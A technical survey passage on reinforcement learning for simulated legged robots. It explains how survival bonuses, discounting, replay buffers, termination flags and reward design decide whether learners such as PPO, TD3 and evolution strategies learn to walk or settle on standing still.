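| 500 steps | 0.03 | 7.7 | 5 |

With γ at 0.99, a gait that falls at step 200 needs to move at only about 0.6 metres per second to match the return from standing, compared with 16 without discounting. At 0.999 this advantage disappears, and the required speeds are slightly higher than without discounting because the discounted sum for standing also counts bonuses beyond the time limit.

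Discounting also makes better balance less valuable to a wobbly robot relative to moving forward. For a Humanoid that stands with a 0.001 chance of toppling per step, perfect balance would add about 1,840 points without discounting, while an extra point of forward reward per step would add only 632. With γ at 0.99, perfect balance would add 45 points and the extra forward reward 91. The learner then gains more by moving than by perfecting its balance, provided that moving doesn't make it much less stable.

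These sums hold only from the starting state. At step 150, the gait that falls at step 200 has 50 steps left, so it would need a forward reward of 7.7 to match a robot that stopped there and stood. Policy-gradient methods calculate advantages for all the states they visit. The early strides of this gait can therefore compare well with standing while the last ones compare badly, so updates can preserve the start of the gait and change the end.

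Discounting also has the drawback of making diving more attractive. In the earlier example, without discounting, Hopper's bonus of 1 made the slow, stable shuffle worth far more than the 30-step dive. At γ = 0.99, the dive is worth 130 points and the shuffle 105. The bonus has to exceed about 1.3 for the shuffle to be worth more, compared with 0.07 without discounting. This may be another reason why policy-gradient methods benefit from a large bonus.

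### Experiments on discounting

A direct test would be to train a walker with the same survival bonus at several discount factors and count how many runs end with the walker standing still. The closest published experiments measure something slightly different.

In *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) tested discounting in a task with no falls and no survival bonus. Evolutionary methods easily score more than 300 on Swimmer, and the best result the researchers found in the literature was 362, from ARS. Methods that discount barely reached 100, and many runs got stuck at around 40. The researchers plotted the speed of three typical policies over an episode. The two poor policies reached a high speed at the start, for example by throwing the tail forward, and then slowed down or stopped. The good policy swam steadily, like a snake.

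With γ at 0.99, the early burst has the higher discounted return, so the learners had found the behaviour their objective rewarded. When Franceschetti and colleagues raised γ to 0.9999, TRPO, TD3, SAC and TQC all passed 300, although two were somewhat unstable. This is good evidence that discounting can change which behaviour a learner settles on. In Swimmer, discounting makes the result worse by favouring a short burst over steady movement, just as it favours the dive in the Hopper example.

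Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, varied the discount factor on Hopper, which has falls and a survival bonus. They trained TD3 with γ from 0.9 to 1, using five seeds for each value. The average undiscounted return peaked at about 3,200 near γ = 0.99 and declined on both sides. They attribute the decline below 0.99 to short-sighted behaviour and the decline above it to unstable learning. Discounting would also lead us to expect a drop above 0.99, because a higher γ makes standing more valuable relative to an unstable gait. The paper reports returns but not gaits, so we can't tell whether any robots trained at high γ stood still.

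Raising γ doesn't always make the best discounted policy maximize total return. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states and an exit. Moving from the first state to the second loses 1 point, moving back earns γ, and leaving from the second state loses 1. An agent that starts in the first state and goes back and forth forever has a discounted return of −1, because each gain cancels the discounted loss that follows it. Leaving gives −1 − γ, so the best discounted policy never leaves, however close γ is to 1. Without discounting, that policy's total return falls without limit, whereas leaving loses only 2 points.

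Some evidence suggests that a policy-gradient method can manage without discounting. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) introduces ATRPO, a version of TRPO that maximises the average reward per step. It outperformed ordinary TRPO by a significant margin on MuJoCo tasks, even when TRPO used the best discount factor for each one. But ATRPO also treats falls differently. It charges a fixed cost C for each fall and resets the robot, to simulate a task that never ends. If a robot falls every T steps, its average reward is

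b + f − C/T

A standing robot averages b, so the bonus cancels and the gait wins whenever f exceeds C/T. If the gait falls every 200 steps and the penalty C is 200, f only has to exceed 1 point per step. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate discounting. ATRPO was largely insensitive to the size of the penalty, but penalties of 200 and 500 made it worse on Humanoid, which fits the arithmetic in one respect.

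A cleaner experiment would give an evolution strategy the discounted return instead of the undiscounted sum of rewards and change nothing else. If fewer runs then ended with the agent standing still, discounting would be the cause.

### Swapping rewards between PPO and an evolution strategy

Pagliuca and colleagues compared OpenAI's evolution strategy with PPO on five PyBullet robots. They ran each method ten times on each robot, in most cases for 50 million steps. The standard reward gives a bonus of 2 for Humanoid and 1 for the others, and subtracts 1 point for a fall. The penalties for electricity use and stalled motors are more than four times as large for Humanoid as for the other robots.

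Under this reward, the evolution strategy scored higher than PPO on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2D, and PPO scored higher on Humanoid. But when Pagliuca and colleagues measured how many metres the robots had travelled towards the target, those trained with PPO were much better at walking. In most runs, the evolution strategy had found a posture that let the first four robots stay still, collecting the bonus while keeping the penalties low. Its Humanoid moved about on the spot to delay its fall.

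They then redesigned the reward for the evolution strategy, starting with progress towards the target alone and adding terms where robots misbehaved.

| Robot | Redesigned reward | Problem that the extra terms addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2D | progress only | none |
| HalfCheetah | progress, less 0.1 for each joint at its limit | in some runs, the robot didn't use all its joints properly |
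| Ant | HalfCheetah's terms, plus a bonus of 0.01 and a stall cost with a weight of 0.01 | in some runs, the robot slid forward and fell, or stayed still |
| Humanoid | Ant's terms with the bonus raised to 0.75, plus penalties for pushing joints past their limits and for facing away from the target | unrealistic jumps, falls and poor steering |

The Humanoid jumped by exploiting the simulator. It pushed its joints past their limits for several steps and then reversed its motors, so that the motors' torque added to the torque the simulator was applying to force the joints back. This launched the robot towards the target at high speed, and then it fell.

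With the redesigned rewards, the evolution strategy learned to walk effectively on Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, and did fairly well on Ant and in most Humanoid runs. Hopper and Walker2D had stood still when they received a bonus of 1, but walked when rewarded only for progress.

PPO, by contrast, performed much worse than under the standard reward on every robot except Humanoid. It never began to improve on Hopper and Walker2D, while on HalfCheetah and Ant it improved at first and then got worse as learning became unstable. Pagliuca and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a bonus close to the standard size to start improving and avoid unstable learning, and that the standard cost terms also help.

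The exception, Humanoid, fits this conclusion because it was the only robot that kept a substantial bonus, at 0.75. Ant's fell to 0.01, and the others lost theirs altogether. The failures on Hopper and Walker2D also rule out avoiding effort penalties as the reason learners without a bonus fall early, because their redesigned reward had no such penalties.

The swap experiment is weaker evidence about which difference between the methods matters. Pagliuca and colleagues propose noise as a hypothesis and conclude only that noisy policies seem to be an important cause. But PPO also usually discounts future rewards, and it gives credit to single actions. With a survival bonus of 1 per step and γ at 0.99, a gait that falls at step 200 needs a forward reward of 0.15 per step to match standing still, compared with 4 without discounting. The swap would probably have produced much the same results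 if discounting were the main cause.

### Evidence for and against the noise account

Milano and Nolfi later compared PyBullet's Hopper and Walker2D with and without the bonus, again running each setting ten times and measuring distance. Robots trained with the evolution strategy walked without the bonus but stood still with it, covering almost no distance. Those trained with PPO fell after a few steps without the bonus and did better with it. The effect therefore appears in a comparison focused on the bonus.

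In Milano and Nolfi's other results, some methods with noisy policies learned without the bonus, while one with a deterministic policy often needed it. TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, failed without the bonus on Walker2D and in some runs on Hopper. SAC trains a noisy policy and walked without the bonus in most runs. Milano and Nolfi infer that the methods also differ in how well they explore, regardless of policy noise. PPO learned to walk without the bonus in a third task, a two-legged walker on difficult ground, where adding the bonus reduced the distance travelled with every method. In the study by Kota and colleagues, TRPO also learned to make MuJoCo's Walker travel without a bonus.

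Milano and Nolfi also varied the noise within the evolution strategy, on PyBullet's Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 improved performance on Hopper and Humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2D. When they switched to the kind of noise PPO uses, which starts with a standard deviation close to 1, performance dropped significantly on all three. This supports the claim that large noise makes the task harder. But they report only the robots' performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise stops an evolution strategy from settling on standing still.

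One could test this by running the evolution strategy under the standard reward with several sizes of action noise between 0.01 and 1, and counting the runs that end in a motionless pose. A quicker test would be to add noise as large as PPO's to the standing policies the evolution strategy has already found, and measure how long they stay up. Falls within about 100 steps would confirm the premise that noise makes standing still hard to sustain, but if the policies stood for most of the episode, PPO's success would need another explanation.

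### When PPO might still stand still

Noisy actions and discounting don't guarantee that a robot trained with PPO will learn to walk. In the experiments that Reda and colleagues describe, PPO failed with the weakest motors, though they don't say whether those robots stood still or did something else.

Noise may also protect less against standing still when the policy outputs target joint angles instead of torques. Noise in torques acts on the body directly, but joint controllers smooth out rapid changes in target angles, so the body may hold the same pose under much more noise. This could partly explain why Reda and colleagues saw more standing with joint targets, though they trained with TD3, and nobody appears to have measured the effect for PPO.

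Recent projects mostly combine PPO with a bonus and don't test either one separately. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) compares PPO with two newer methods on a 19-term reward that includes an alive bonus, using a discount factor of 0.99 for all three. *Olaf* (2025), which uses PPO to train a walking robot modelled on an animated character, gives survival a weight of 20 and, in the walking policy, horizontal velocity a weight of 2.5. The reward also includes large terms for matching joint positions, so we can't tell from the weights alone how attractive standing still would be. Random forces disturb the robot during training. Like action noise, they make a fixed pose unreliable, but they don't fade as the policy's actions become less random.

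The clearest recent figures for Humanoid come from Fu and colleagues, who trained with PPO on a reward for moving at 0.5 metres per second plus an alive bonus. In their main run, after at least 10 million training steps, episodes lasted an average of 123.5 steps with their method and 78.5 with the baseline. Both robots were falling within two seconds on average, so neither came close to standing for 1,000 steps, the behaviour in which evolution strategies get stuck. In a separate comparison after 2.6 million steps, plain PPO moved more jerkily than their method but had longer episodes.

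## How replay and critics change the picture

DDPG, TD3 and SAC store past experience in a replay buffer, while PPO discards it. Their critics also estimate the value of individual actions, whereas PPO's critic estimates only the value of states. As a result, a robot's first clumsy steps can keep shaping the policy long after those episodes ended in a fall.

### One cycle of TD3

TD3 trains a policy π, which outputs one action for each state, and two critics, Q₁ and Q₂. One cycle runs as follows, with the settings that Nilsson and Cully (2021), in *Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites*, list for their experiments:

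1. The robot takes the action π(s) plus some random noise. The program stores the transition (s, a, r, s′, d), where the flag d is 1 if the robot fell on this step and 0 otherwise. The buffer holds the latest million transitions.
2. The program draws 256 stored transitions at random.
3. For each one, it computes the target y = r + γ(1 − d) × min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)). Here a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′, plus a little noise.
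4. It adjusts both critics so that their estimates for (s, a) move closer to y.
5. On every second cycle, it changes the policy's weights so that the action in each sampled state moves up the slope of Q₁.

Critics tend to overestimate, and an overestimate in one target carries over into the next, so TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It also computes its targets with copies of the networks that move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones at each update. DDPG, the older method, has a single critic. SAC samples its actions from a distribution and adds a reward for varied actions.

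### What the buffer keeps from a lunge

In the earlier example, the Humanoid steps forward with a forward reward of 2 per step and falls at step 200. Parameter-space search keeps only the episode's return of 1,400, which is lower than the 5,000 points for standing. A replay buffer stores all 200 transitions. Each has a reward of 7 (under the older rule, which paid the bonus on the falling step too), and only the last has d = 1.

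At first the critic gives the start and end of the lunge the same value. Suppose its estimates begin at zero and it updates every transition once per pass. After one pass, every step has a value of 7. After two, the last step still has 7 and all the others have 7 + 0.99 × 7 = 13.93. Each pass carries the effect of the fall back by one more step, so the value at the start needs 200 passes to settle, which is why it helps to use a transition many times. A neural network also spreads each correction to similar states, which can speed up this process or distort it.

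Once the estimates have settled, a step with k steps left, counting itself, has a value of

700 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ)

The lunge is worth 606 points at its start, 444 with 100 steps left and 34 with five left, while standing still is worth 500 throughout. The critic therefore rates roughly the first 75 steps of the lunge above standing and the rest below it, which the lunge's total of 1,400 does not show.

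The value of a stored step can also change later, because the target uses the action that the policy would take now. If the policy learns to recover its balance where it used to fall, and can then keep going indefinitely, the value of the step that was worth 444 points rises to 700, even though the robot has not repeated it. PPO would need new episodes to learn the same thing.

One lunge can't show which action caused the fall, because it contains only one action for each state. The critic also needs episodes in which the robot reached similar states but acted differently. Suppose a second robot reaches nearly the same pose five steps before the fall, bends its knee further and stays up for another 60 steps. The critic can then compare the original action, worth 34 points, with the deeper bend, worth 317, and the slope between them points towards the deeper bend. Action noise or a population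 of different policies can supply such comparisons.

Khadka and Tumer (2018), in *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much step-by-step rewards matter, using a double pendulum that has to stay upright. DDPG solved the ordinary task in under 3,000 episodes, while an evolutionary algorithm needed about 22,000. They then gave all the reward as a lump sum at the last step of the episode. The evolutionary algorithm took as long as before, because it uses only the total, but DDPG failed entirely. This supports the idea that replay-based methods learn quickly because they use the timing of each reward. The test is somewhat unfair to DDPG, however, because the critic also had no information about how much reward had already accumulated.

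A Humanoid that stands for a whole episode adds 1,000 transitions to the replay buffer and a 200-step lunge adds only 200, so if half of all episodes were lunges, they would make up a sixth of the data. The buffer also discards its oldest transitions once it is full, so after 1,000 episodes of nothing but standing, a buffer of a million transitions contains no lunges. A learner that settles into standing too early could lose the experience that might have got it moving.

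### The termination flag and the time limit

Without the factor (1 − d), the target for a fall would include the critic's estimate for the fallen state. Nothing would correct that estimate, because the simulator stops at a fall and the buffer has no transitions that start from the fallen state. Neither Khadka and Tumer nor Nilsson and Cully show the flag d in their formulas, probably as shorthand.

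The opposite mistake is to set d to 1 at the time limit, which gives a standing Humanoid's last step the target of 5 points instead of 500 from the earlier example. One wrong target in 1,000 may seem harmless, but the critic can't see the clock. A Humanoid that stands at step 10 looks the same as one that stands at step 1,000, so the critic learns an average over both. If all the standing states look alike, that average V satisfies

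V = b + γ(1 − 1/H)V

and therefore

V = b / (1 − γ(1 − 1/H))

| Discount factor γ | Time limit H | Correct value of standing | Value with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 500 | 455 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 500 | 334 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,501 |

The error grows with the discount factor and shrinks with longer episodes. It lowers the values of standing and of steady walking without falls by the same proportion, so it doesn't favour standing over walking. But the value of a gait that always falls before the time limit stays correct, so both look worse by comparison and the learner undervalues survival.

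Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, propose two remedies, depending on the goal. If the goal is for the robot to score as much as possible before time runs out, the learner should receive the remaining time as an extra input. If the goal is for it to walk indefinitely, the critic should keep bootstrapping when the time limit interrupts an episode, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

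They tested both ideas with PPO, whose critic also bootstraps, using ten random seeds. For the indefinite version of Hopper and Walker2d, they trained in episodes of 300 steps and tested in episodes of up to a million. PPO with correct bootstrapping did significantly better than standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained in episodes of 1,000 steps. Hopper learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, more than two hours of simulated time, from training episodes of only 200 steps.

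With the remaining time as an input, Hopper hopped forward in 300-step episodes, then threw itself ahead just before the end, when a fall could no longer reduce its reward. Standard PPO with no discounting (γ = 1) instead learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus. So PPO can also learn to stand still, as the break-even arithmetic would suggest for undiscounted rewards. But the lack of discounting is probably not the whole explanation. Without the remaining-time input, the undiscounted targets for the same pose conflict badly, and Pardo and colleagues report that this made training highly unstable.

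Replay can make the error worse, because a stored time-out reflects how an earlier policy behaved. A policy that fell early rarely reached the time limit, but its successor may reach it in every episode. Pardo and colleagues showed this problem in a small grid world where a program had to find a goal within 200 steps. Larger replay buffers made learning much slower when the program treated time-outs as real endings, but buffer size hardly mattered when it bootstrapped correctly. The program kept its values in a table, so the result doesn't directly show how large the effect is for a neural network that controls a walker.

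Reda and colleagues tested the correction on PyBullet's walkers with TD3. It improved results significantly, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily than the others. The error should do most harm on these two, because it occurs only when an episode reaches the time limit.

### Putting gradient-trained policies into a population

Several projects combine parameter-space search with a replay-based method. The search's population of policies adds varied episodes to the replay buffer, and the critic indicates how to change the policies to improve them.

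Khadka and Tumer's version, evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL), has a population of ten policies. In each generation it runs them all, keeps the best, and mutates and recombines the rest. A separate DDPG policy learns from all the policies' transitions. Every one to ten generations, depending on the task, a copy of the DDPG policy replaces the weakest member of the population.

On Hopper and Walker2d, evolution alone converged on balancing without moving. ERL also got stuck there at first, but it later escaped and eventually overtook PPO, though it needed more experience to do so. It also learned to move on Ant, where DDPG alone usually makes no progress.

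The separate DDPG policy may make the escape possible. Suppose it has learned to hop with a forward reward of 2 per step and falls at step 200. Under Hopper's bonus of 1, that gait returns 600 points and standing returns 1,000, so selection would tend to discard a copy of the policy. When rewards are discounted with γ at 0.99, however, the gait is worth 260 points and standing 100. The DDPG policy can therefore keep improving the gait outside the population until it outscores standing in full episodes, and the next copy survives. Khadka and Tumer recorded that selection discarded 37.7% of the copies on Hopper and 22.5% on Walker2d, but these figures cover the whole of training and don't show when the successful copies arrived.

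*CEM-RL* (Pourchot and Sigaud, 2018) has no such protected policy. It builds on the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples policies around a mean, evaluates them, and computes a new mean and spread from the best half. Before evaluation, CEM-RL trains half of the sampled policies for thousands of gradient steps using a critic. If this makes them worse, it discards them and keeps only their transitions in the replay buffer. The critic comes from TD3 in the CEM-TD3 variant and from DDPG in CEM-DDPG.

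The table shows average final returns over ten runs, each with at least 1 million steps of experience.

| Task | Standing still, ignoring costs | CEM | TD3 | CEM-TD3 | CEM-DDPG | ERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,055 | 3,355 | 3,613 | 3,444 | 2,288 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 928 | 3,808 | 4,711 | 2,865 | 2,188 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 487 | 4,027 | 4,251 | 2,170 | 3,716 |
| Swimmer | 0 | 351 | 63 | 75 | 268 | 350 |

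CEM's scores on Hopper and Walker2d are close to what a motionless robot would get. That fits the behaviour Khadka and Tumer saw, although Pourchot and Sigaud report only returns. CEM also had little training in which to improve, since a million steps allow only 1,000 full-length episodes. Random search without the bonus needed an average of 24,000 episodes to reach its target on Walker2d.

Nilsson and Cully's method, PGA-MAP-Elites, looks for many different gaits instead of one. It builds on MAP-Elites, which sorts policies into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. For walkers, the cell depends on how much of the time each foot touches the ground. A Hopper that stands with its foot planted can fill only the cell for constant contact, so it can't displace one that hops, even if it scores much higher. Each round creates 100 new policies. About half come from mutation and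 recombination, and the rest from ten gradient steps using a TD3 critic.

Nilsson and Cully tested PGA-MAP-Elites on PyBullet's Walker2D, Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah with the survival reward in place, using 20 seeds and a million episodes per run. Its best policy outscored TD3's on Walker2D and Hopper, but TD3 scored higher on Ant, and the two did not differ significantly on HalfCheetah. The Hopper result is less convincing than it looks because policies enter the grid on the score from a single episode, and the best Hopper policy did much worse when they averaged its score over ten episodes.

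None of the three projects tested Humanoid, the environment where standing still earns the most reward, so their success on the smaller walkers doesn't show whether a hybrid would also escape the local optimum there.

Copying a gradient-trained policy into a population is called actor injection. *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* (2022), a survey, describes several variations, including one that pairs DDPG with ARS and one that injects a policy only when it performs substantially better than the population. Injection can also harm the search, and *Genetic Drift Regularization* (2024) proposes a way to prevent this in evolution strategies. A likely cause of the harm is that the injected policy's weights lie far from the centre of the search. Averaging them in can then move the centre to a point between two good policies where neither way of walking works.

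### Which part gets the robot moving

Khadka and Tumer credit ERL's escape from standing still to DDPG's action noise and its updates on random batches from the replay buffer, but they didn't remove either one to check. Their ablation removed selection from the evolutionary side on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, which have no survival bonus. Performance fell by about 80%, so selection matters in those tasks, but this doesn't explain how a Hopper learns to move instead of standing still.

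Their settings suggest that noise mattered less than the replayed updates. On Hopper, each member of the population runs five episodes per generation without action noise, so ten standing policies add 50,000 transitions. The noisy DDPG policy runs one episode and adds at most 1,000, or about 2% of the total. Those transitions could still matter, because they may contain most of the unusual actions.

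CEM-TD3 gives a better indication of whether action noise is necessary. Its policies differ in their weights and add no noise to their actions, yet they scored 3,613 on Hopper. Pourchot and Sigaud found no conclusive benefit from adding action noise. A replay-based hybrid can evidently learn to walk without it, as long as something else varies the data.

They also removed the evolutionary part, leaving five policies trained with one shared TD3 critic. The return dropped from 3,613 to 2,056 on Hopper and from 4,711 to 3,934 on Walker2d, so evolution improves the result, probably by filtering out policies spoiled by bad updates. But the five policies still scored far above a motionless robot, as did TD3 alone, and adding TD3 to CEM raised the return on Hopper from 1,055 to 3,613. These learners seem to get beyond the return for standing because of the critic's gradient, not the population.

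In Nilsson and Cully's comparisons, search with mutation and recombination alone filled most of the grid, but with poor policies. Search with the critic's gradient alone filled fewer cells. The gradient found better gaits, while mutation kept the collection diverse.

These experiments show that learners with a critic reach higher returns under a bonus of 1, but not why. The critic gives credit to single actions, replay reuses old steps, and the training targets in all three projects discount future reward at 0.99. Any of these could explain the difference, and none of the ablations separates their effects. We also don't know whether the successful runs ever stood still and then escaped, or learned to step before they could stand, except for what Khadka and Tumer describe for ERL.

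### Where following the critic fails

A critic doesn't prevent a robot from learning to stand still if the survival bonus is large enough. TD3 walkers, for example, stood still under a bonus of 5. Discounting helps little while the first gaits last only about 50 steps.

DDPG can also get stuck with a poor policy. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) analyse this problem in *The problem with DDPG* for deterministic tasks in which most steps earn no reward. Suppose the current policy never reaches the reward, though a random action has occasionally done so. The critic's training targets assume that the robot will follow its current policy from the next step on, so nearly all of them are zero. The critic then becomes flat around the policy's own actions and provides no gradient for improving them. The policy and the targets therefore stay the same, and further training changes nothing even though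 the buffer contains rewarded transitions.

A standing Humanoid is in a partly similar position. If small changes in torque leave it upright, they all have a value of about 500, and the critic is almost flat. But walking rewards aren't sparse. Moving at 0.1 metres per second earns 0.125 points on the same step, which gives the critic at least a slight slope towards moving. Matheron and colleagues prove that replay-based learners can get stuck even with good data, but they don't show that standing robots get stuck this way.

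On Swimmer, the gradient steers the search toward poor policies. CEM alone scored 351, TD3 alone scored 63, and combining them gave only 75. Pourchot and Sigaud suspected that the gradient was deceptive but left the cause open. Later experiments by Franceschetti and colleagues point to discounting, which favours a quick burst over steady swimming. CEM ranks policies by total return, so it does not share this bias.

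ERL scored 350 on the same task, probably because only one of its policies follows the gradient and selection can reject copies of that policy. Khadka and Tumer found that selection discarded 76% of these copies on Swimmer. In CEM-TD3, half of every generation follows the critic, and the burst may still score highest early on, when all the policies swim badly. This can't be the whole explanation, because CEM-DDPG has the same structure and reached 268.

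Selecting by total return therefore lets ERL succeed on Swimmer but holds it back on Hopper. Total return is a better guide than discounted return when the robot can't fall and must keep moving, but a worse one when the robot's first steps end in a fall.

### Replay-based training of humanoids since 2025

Most projects that train humanoid robots in simulation have used PPO, which learns quickly when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) showed that TD3 can also benefit from parallel simulation. They trained on batches of 32,768 transitions and used a critic that predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single average. FastTD3 solved a range of tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid problems, in under three hours on one GPU. Earlier algorithms had still not solved many HumanoidBench tasks after 48 hours.

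Seo and colleagues suggest that the variety among parallel robots compensates for TD3's weak exploration. That variety may matter more than the old attempts stored in the buffer, because their buffer holds a fixed number of steps for each robot. If that number is 1,000, a robot that stands for one full episode overwrites everything it did before. Lunges then remain in the data only if other robots are still lunging.

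They also changed one of the simulation packages to save each robot's last observation before resetting it. The critic needs this observation for bootstrapping when an episode runs out of time.

For most of their experiments, Seo and colleagues kept reward functions that other researchers had tuned for PPO. On a humanoid called G1, one such reward produced a natural walk with PPO but abrupt arm movements with FastTD3. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but PPO trained slowly under them and ended up walking too slowly to be useful. As in the reward swap between PPO and an evolution strategy, a reward that worked well with one algorithm worked badly with another. Seo and colleagues tested eight design choices, including the number of parallel robots, the batch size and the exploration noise. They did not test the survival bonus or the termination rule, so their results don't show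 how large the bonus can be before it harms this kind of training.

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) extends FastTD3 and FastSAC, a version of SAC, to controlling all of a humanoid's joints. It reports better performance when the target uses the average of the two critics' estimates instead of the lower one. Seo and colleagues had found the lower estimate generally better for networks without layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network.

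This choice could affect whether an agent learns to stand still. Suppose both critics estimate 500 points for a familiar standing state, but 480 and 540 for an unfamiliar state in mid-stride. Using the lower estimate puts the stride at 480, below standing, while using the average puts it at 510, above standing. The link to standing still is a conjecture, because the reported gains are in overall performance.

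## Repairs to the reward, the termination rule and the search

A designer can keep the same learning algorithm and change the reward, the rule that ends an episode, or the way the search explores. The simplest changes have clear limits. With the survival bonus subtracted, evolution strategies learned to walk, but PPO still fell over. Reda and colleagues used a wider range of starting poses only for Walker2D.

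### Rewards that cannot go below zero

If no step can have a negative reward, ending an episode early can never raise the total. Hämäläinen and colleagues removed the pendulum's false optimum this way, by turning its costs into exponential rewards. The same change works for a walking robot's effort penalties, but it adds a survival bonus that the designer may not notice.

Suppose an effort penalty p ranges from 0 to 1, and the designer replaces −p with 1 − p. This adds 1 point to every step before a fall, which is a survival bonus. A motionless robot uses little effort, so it receives nearly the full point. The exponential form e^(−p) has a similar effect because it also equals 1 at zero effort. With five such terms, each weighted 0.5, a resting robot can receive up to 2.5 points per step.

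Exponential terms can also weaken the incentive to start moving. Many walking robots receive a reward of e^(−error²/σ²) for matching a commanded speed, where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. With σ² at 0.25 and a command of 1 metre per second, speeding up from 0 to 0.1 metres per second raises the reward by only 0.02, while speeding up from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it by 0.16. A reward proportional to speed would increase by the same amount in both cases.

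Another option is to floor the total reward at zero, so that the robot receives max(0, r) instead of r. The open-source training code legged_gym does this, and so does *SafeExplorer* (2026) for a simulated four-legged robot, the Go1. The floor removes the incentive to fall early without adding a constant to every step's reward. But it also turns every negative reward into 0, so the effort penalty has no effect on the clumsiest movements. If a robot earns 0.3 for its task and loses 0.5 for effort, its reward is 0, and it stays at 0 whether the effort penalty falls to 0.4 or rises to 5.

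There is little direct evidence for the floor. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) tests a narrower kind of clipping on the Pendubot (a two-link pendulum) and a Franka robot arm. Capping the squared-velocity error at 4 prevented performance from collapsing at high values of the reward coefficient β, with five seeds per setting. The cap limits only one penalty, whereas a floor on the total reward can cancel the effect of every term at once. Neither system walks, so the result is only weak support for clipping a walker's reward.

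### A single penalty for falling

A designer can also leave the rewards unchanged and subtract a fixed amount C when the robot falls. We can compare this with a survival bonus using four Hopper policies in episodes of 1,000 steps, ignoring control costs and discounting.

| Policy | No bonus or penalty | Bonus of 1 per step | Penalty of 200 per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait: 200 steps at f = 2, then a fall | 400 | 600 | 200 |
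| Shuffle: 1,000 steps at f = 0.05 | 50 | 1,050 | 50 |
| Standing still | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Dive: 30 steps at f = 4, then a fall | 120 | 150 | −80 |

The penalty ranks the unstable gait first and the dive last, which is the order most likely to lead to walking. Any C between 120 and 350 would produce the same order. A survival bonus between about 0.12 and 0.44 would also produce it, which suggests that the default bonus of 1 is too large for these policies.

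Without discounting, the penalty is the same whether the robot falls at step 20 or step 900, so a robot that can't yet balance gets no higher return for staying up slightly longer while going nowhere. With discounting, it does get a higher return, because the penalty for a later fall is smaller. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 200 is equivalent to a survival bonus of 2 per step, by the earlier conversion.

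By the same conversion, some penalties in use are almost negligible. *SafeExplorer* subtracts 1 point when an episode of its HalfCheetah task terminates. At γ = 0.99, that is equivalent to a survival bonus of only 0.01 per step, so any strong deterrent against termination has to come from the lost forward reward.

For methods with a critic, the penalty can go into the critic's target instead of the reward. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) gives terminal states a low value instead of the usual zero. It tests simple tasks with rewards shifted to be always positive or always negative. With negative rewards and a terminal value of zero, none of the tested algorithms learned the best policy for Pendulum. This confirms that the sign problem occurs in practice, although none of the tasks involves walking.

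### A bonus that shrinks during training

Another idea is to pay the survival bonus while the robot learns to balance and then reduce it. By the break-even formula, a gait with forward reward f that falls after T of H steps outscores standing still once the bonus drops below

b = f / (H/T − 1)

With f = 2, T = 200 and H = 1,000, that value is 0.5. Humanoid's bonus of 5 would therefore have to shrink by 90% before an evolution strategy selected this gait over standing.

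Shrinking the bonus may help fewer learners than it seems. The bonus hurts evolution strategies most, but they can often learn without it from the start. PPO seems to need the bonus early on, but discounting with γ = 0.99 already makes the incentive to stand much weaker. Shrinking the bonus therefore seems most useful for PPO with γ closer to 1. A replay-based method would also have to recalculate its stored rewards, because old transitions would still contain the larger bonus.

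The closest tested example is a temporary reward for movement. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to reach a target. Early in training, they rewarded it for moving towards the target at any speed. They removed this reward once the main task reward reached half its maximum, so it could help the robot get started without affecting the final behaviour. They found the reward beneficial but don't report results without it. Unlike a survival bonus, it gives nothing to a motionless robot.

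### Rewarding arrival instead of speed

The main reward in that project depends on where the robot is at the end of an episode. During the last T_r seconds, each step pays

r = (1/T_r) × 1/(1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target in metres. Before that, the task reward is zero. The episodes last 6 seconds, T_r is 1 second, and the target is between 1 and 5 metres from the start. The robot also pays penalties throughout the episode for collisions, joint torques and abrupt movements.

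Slowing down before a jump or walking around an obstacle does not reduce the task reward as long as the robot arrives in time. A robot that stands still gets about 4% of the maximum task reward if the target is 5 metres away, but half if it is 1 metre away.

Rudin and colleagues compared this reward with two others, one for matching a commanded velocity and one given at every step for closeness to the target. They trained separate policies for each terrain in simulation and recorded the hardest version on which each method succeeded at least 95% of the time.

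| Terrain | Velocity reward | Closeness at every step | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, step height | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles, length | 0.35 m | failed | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

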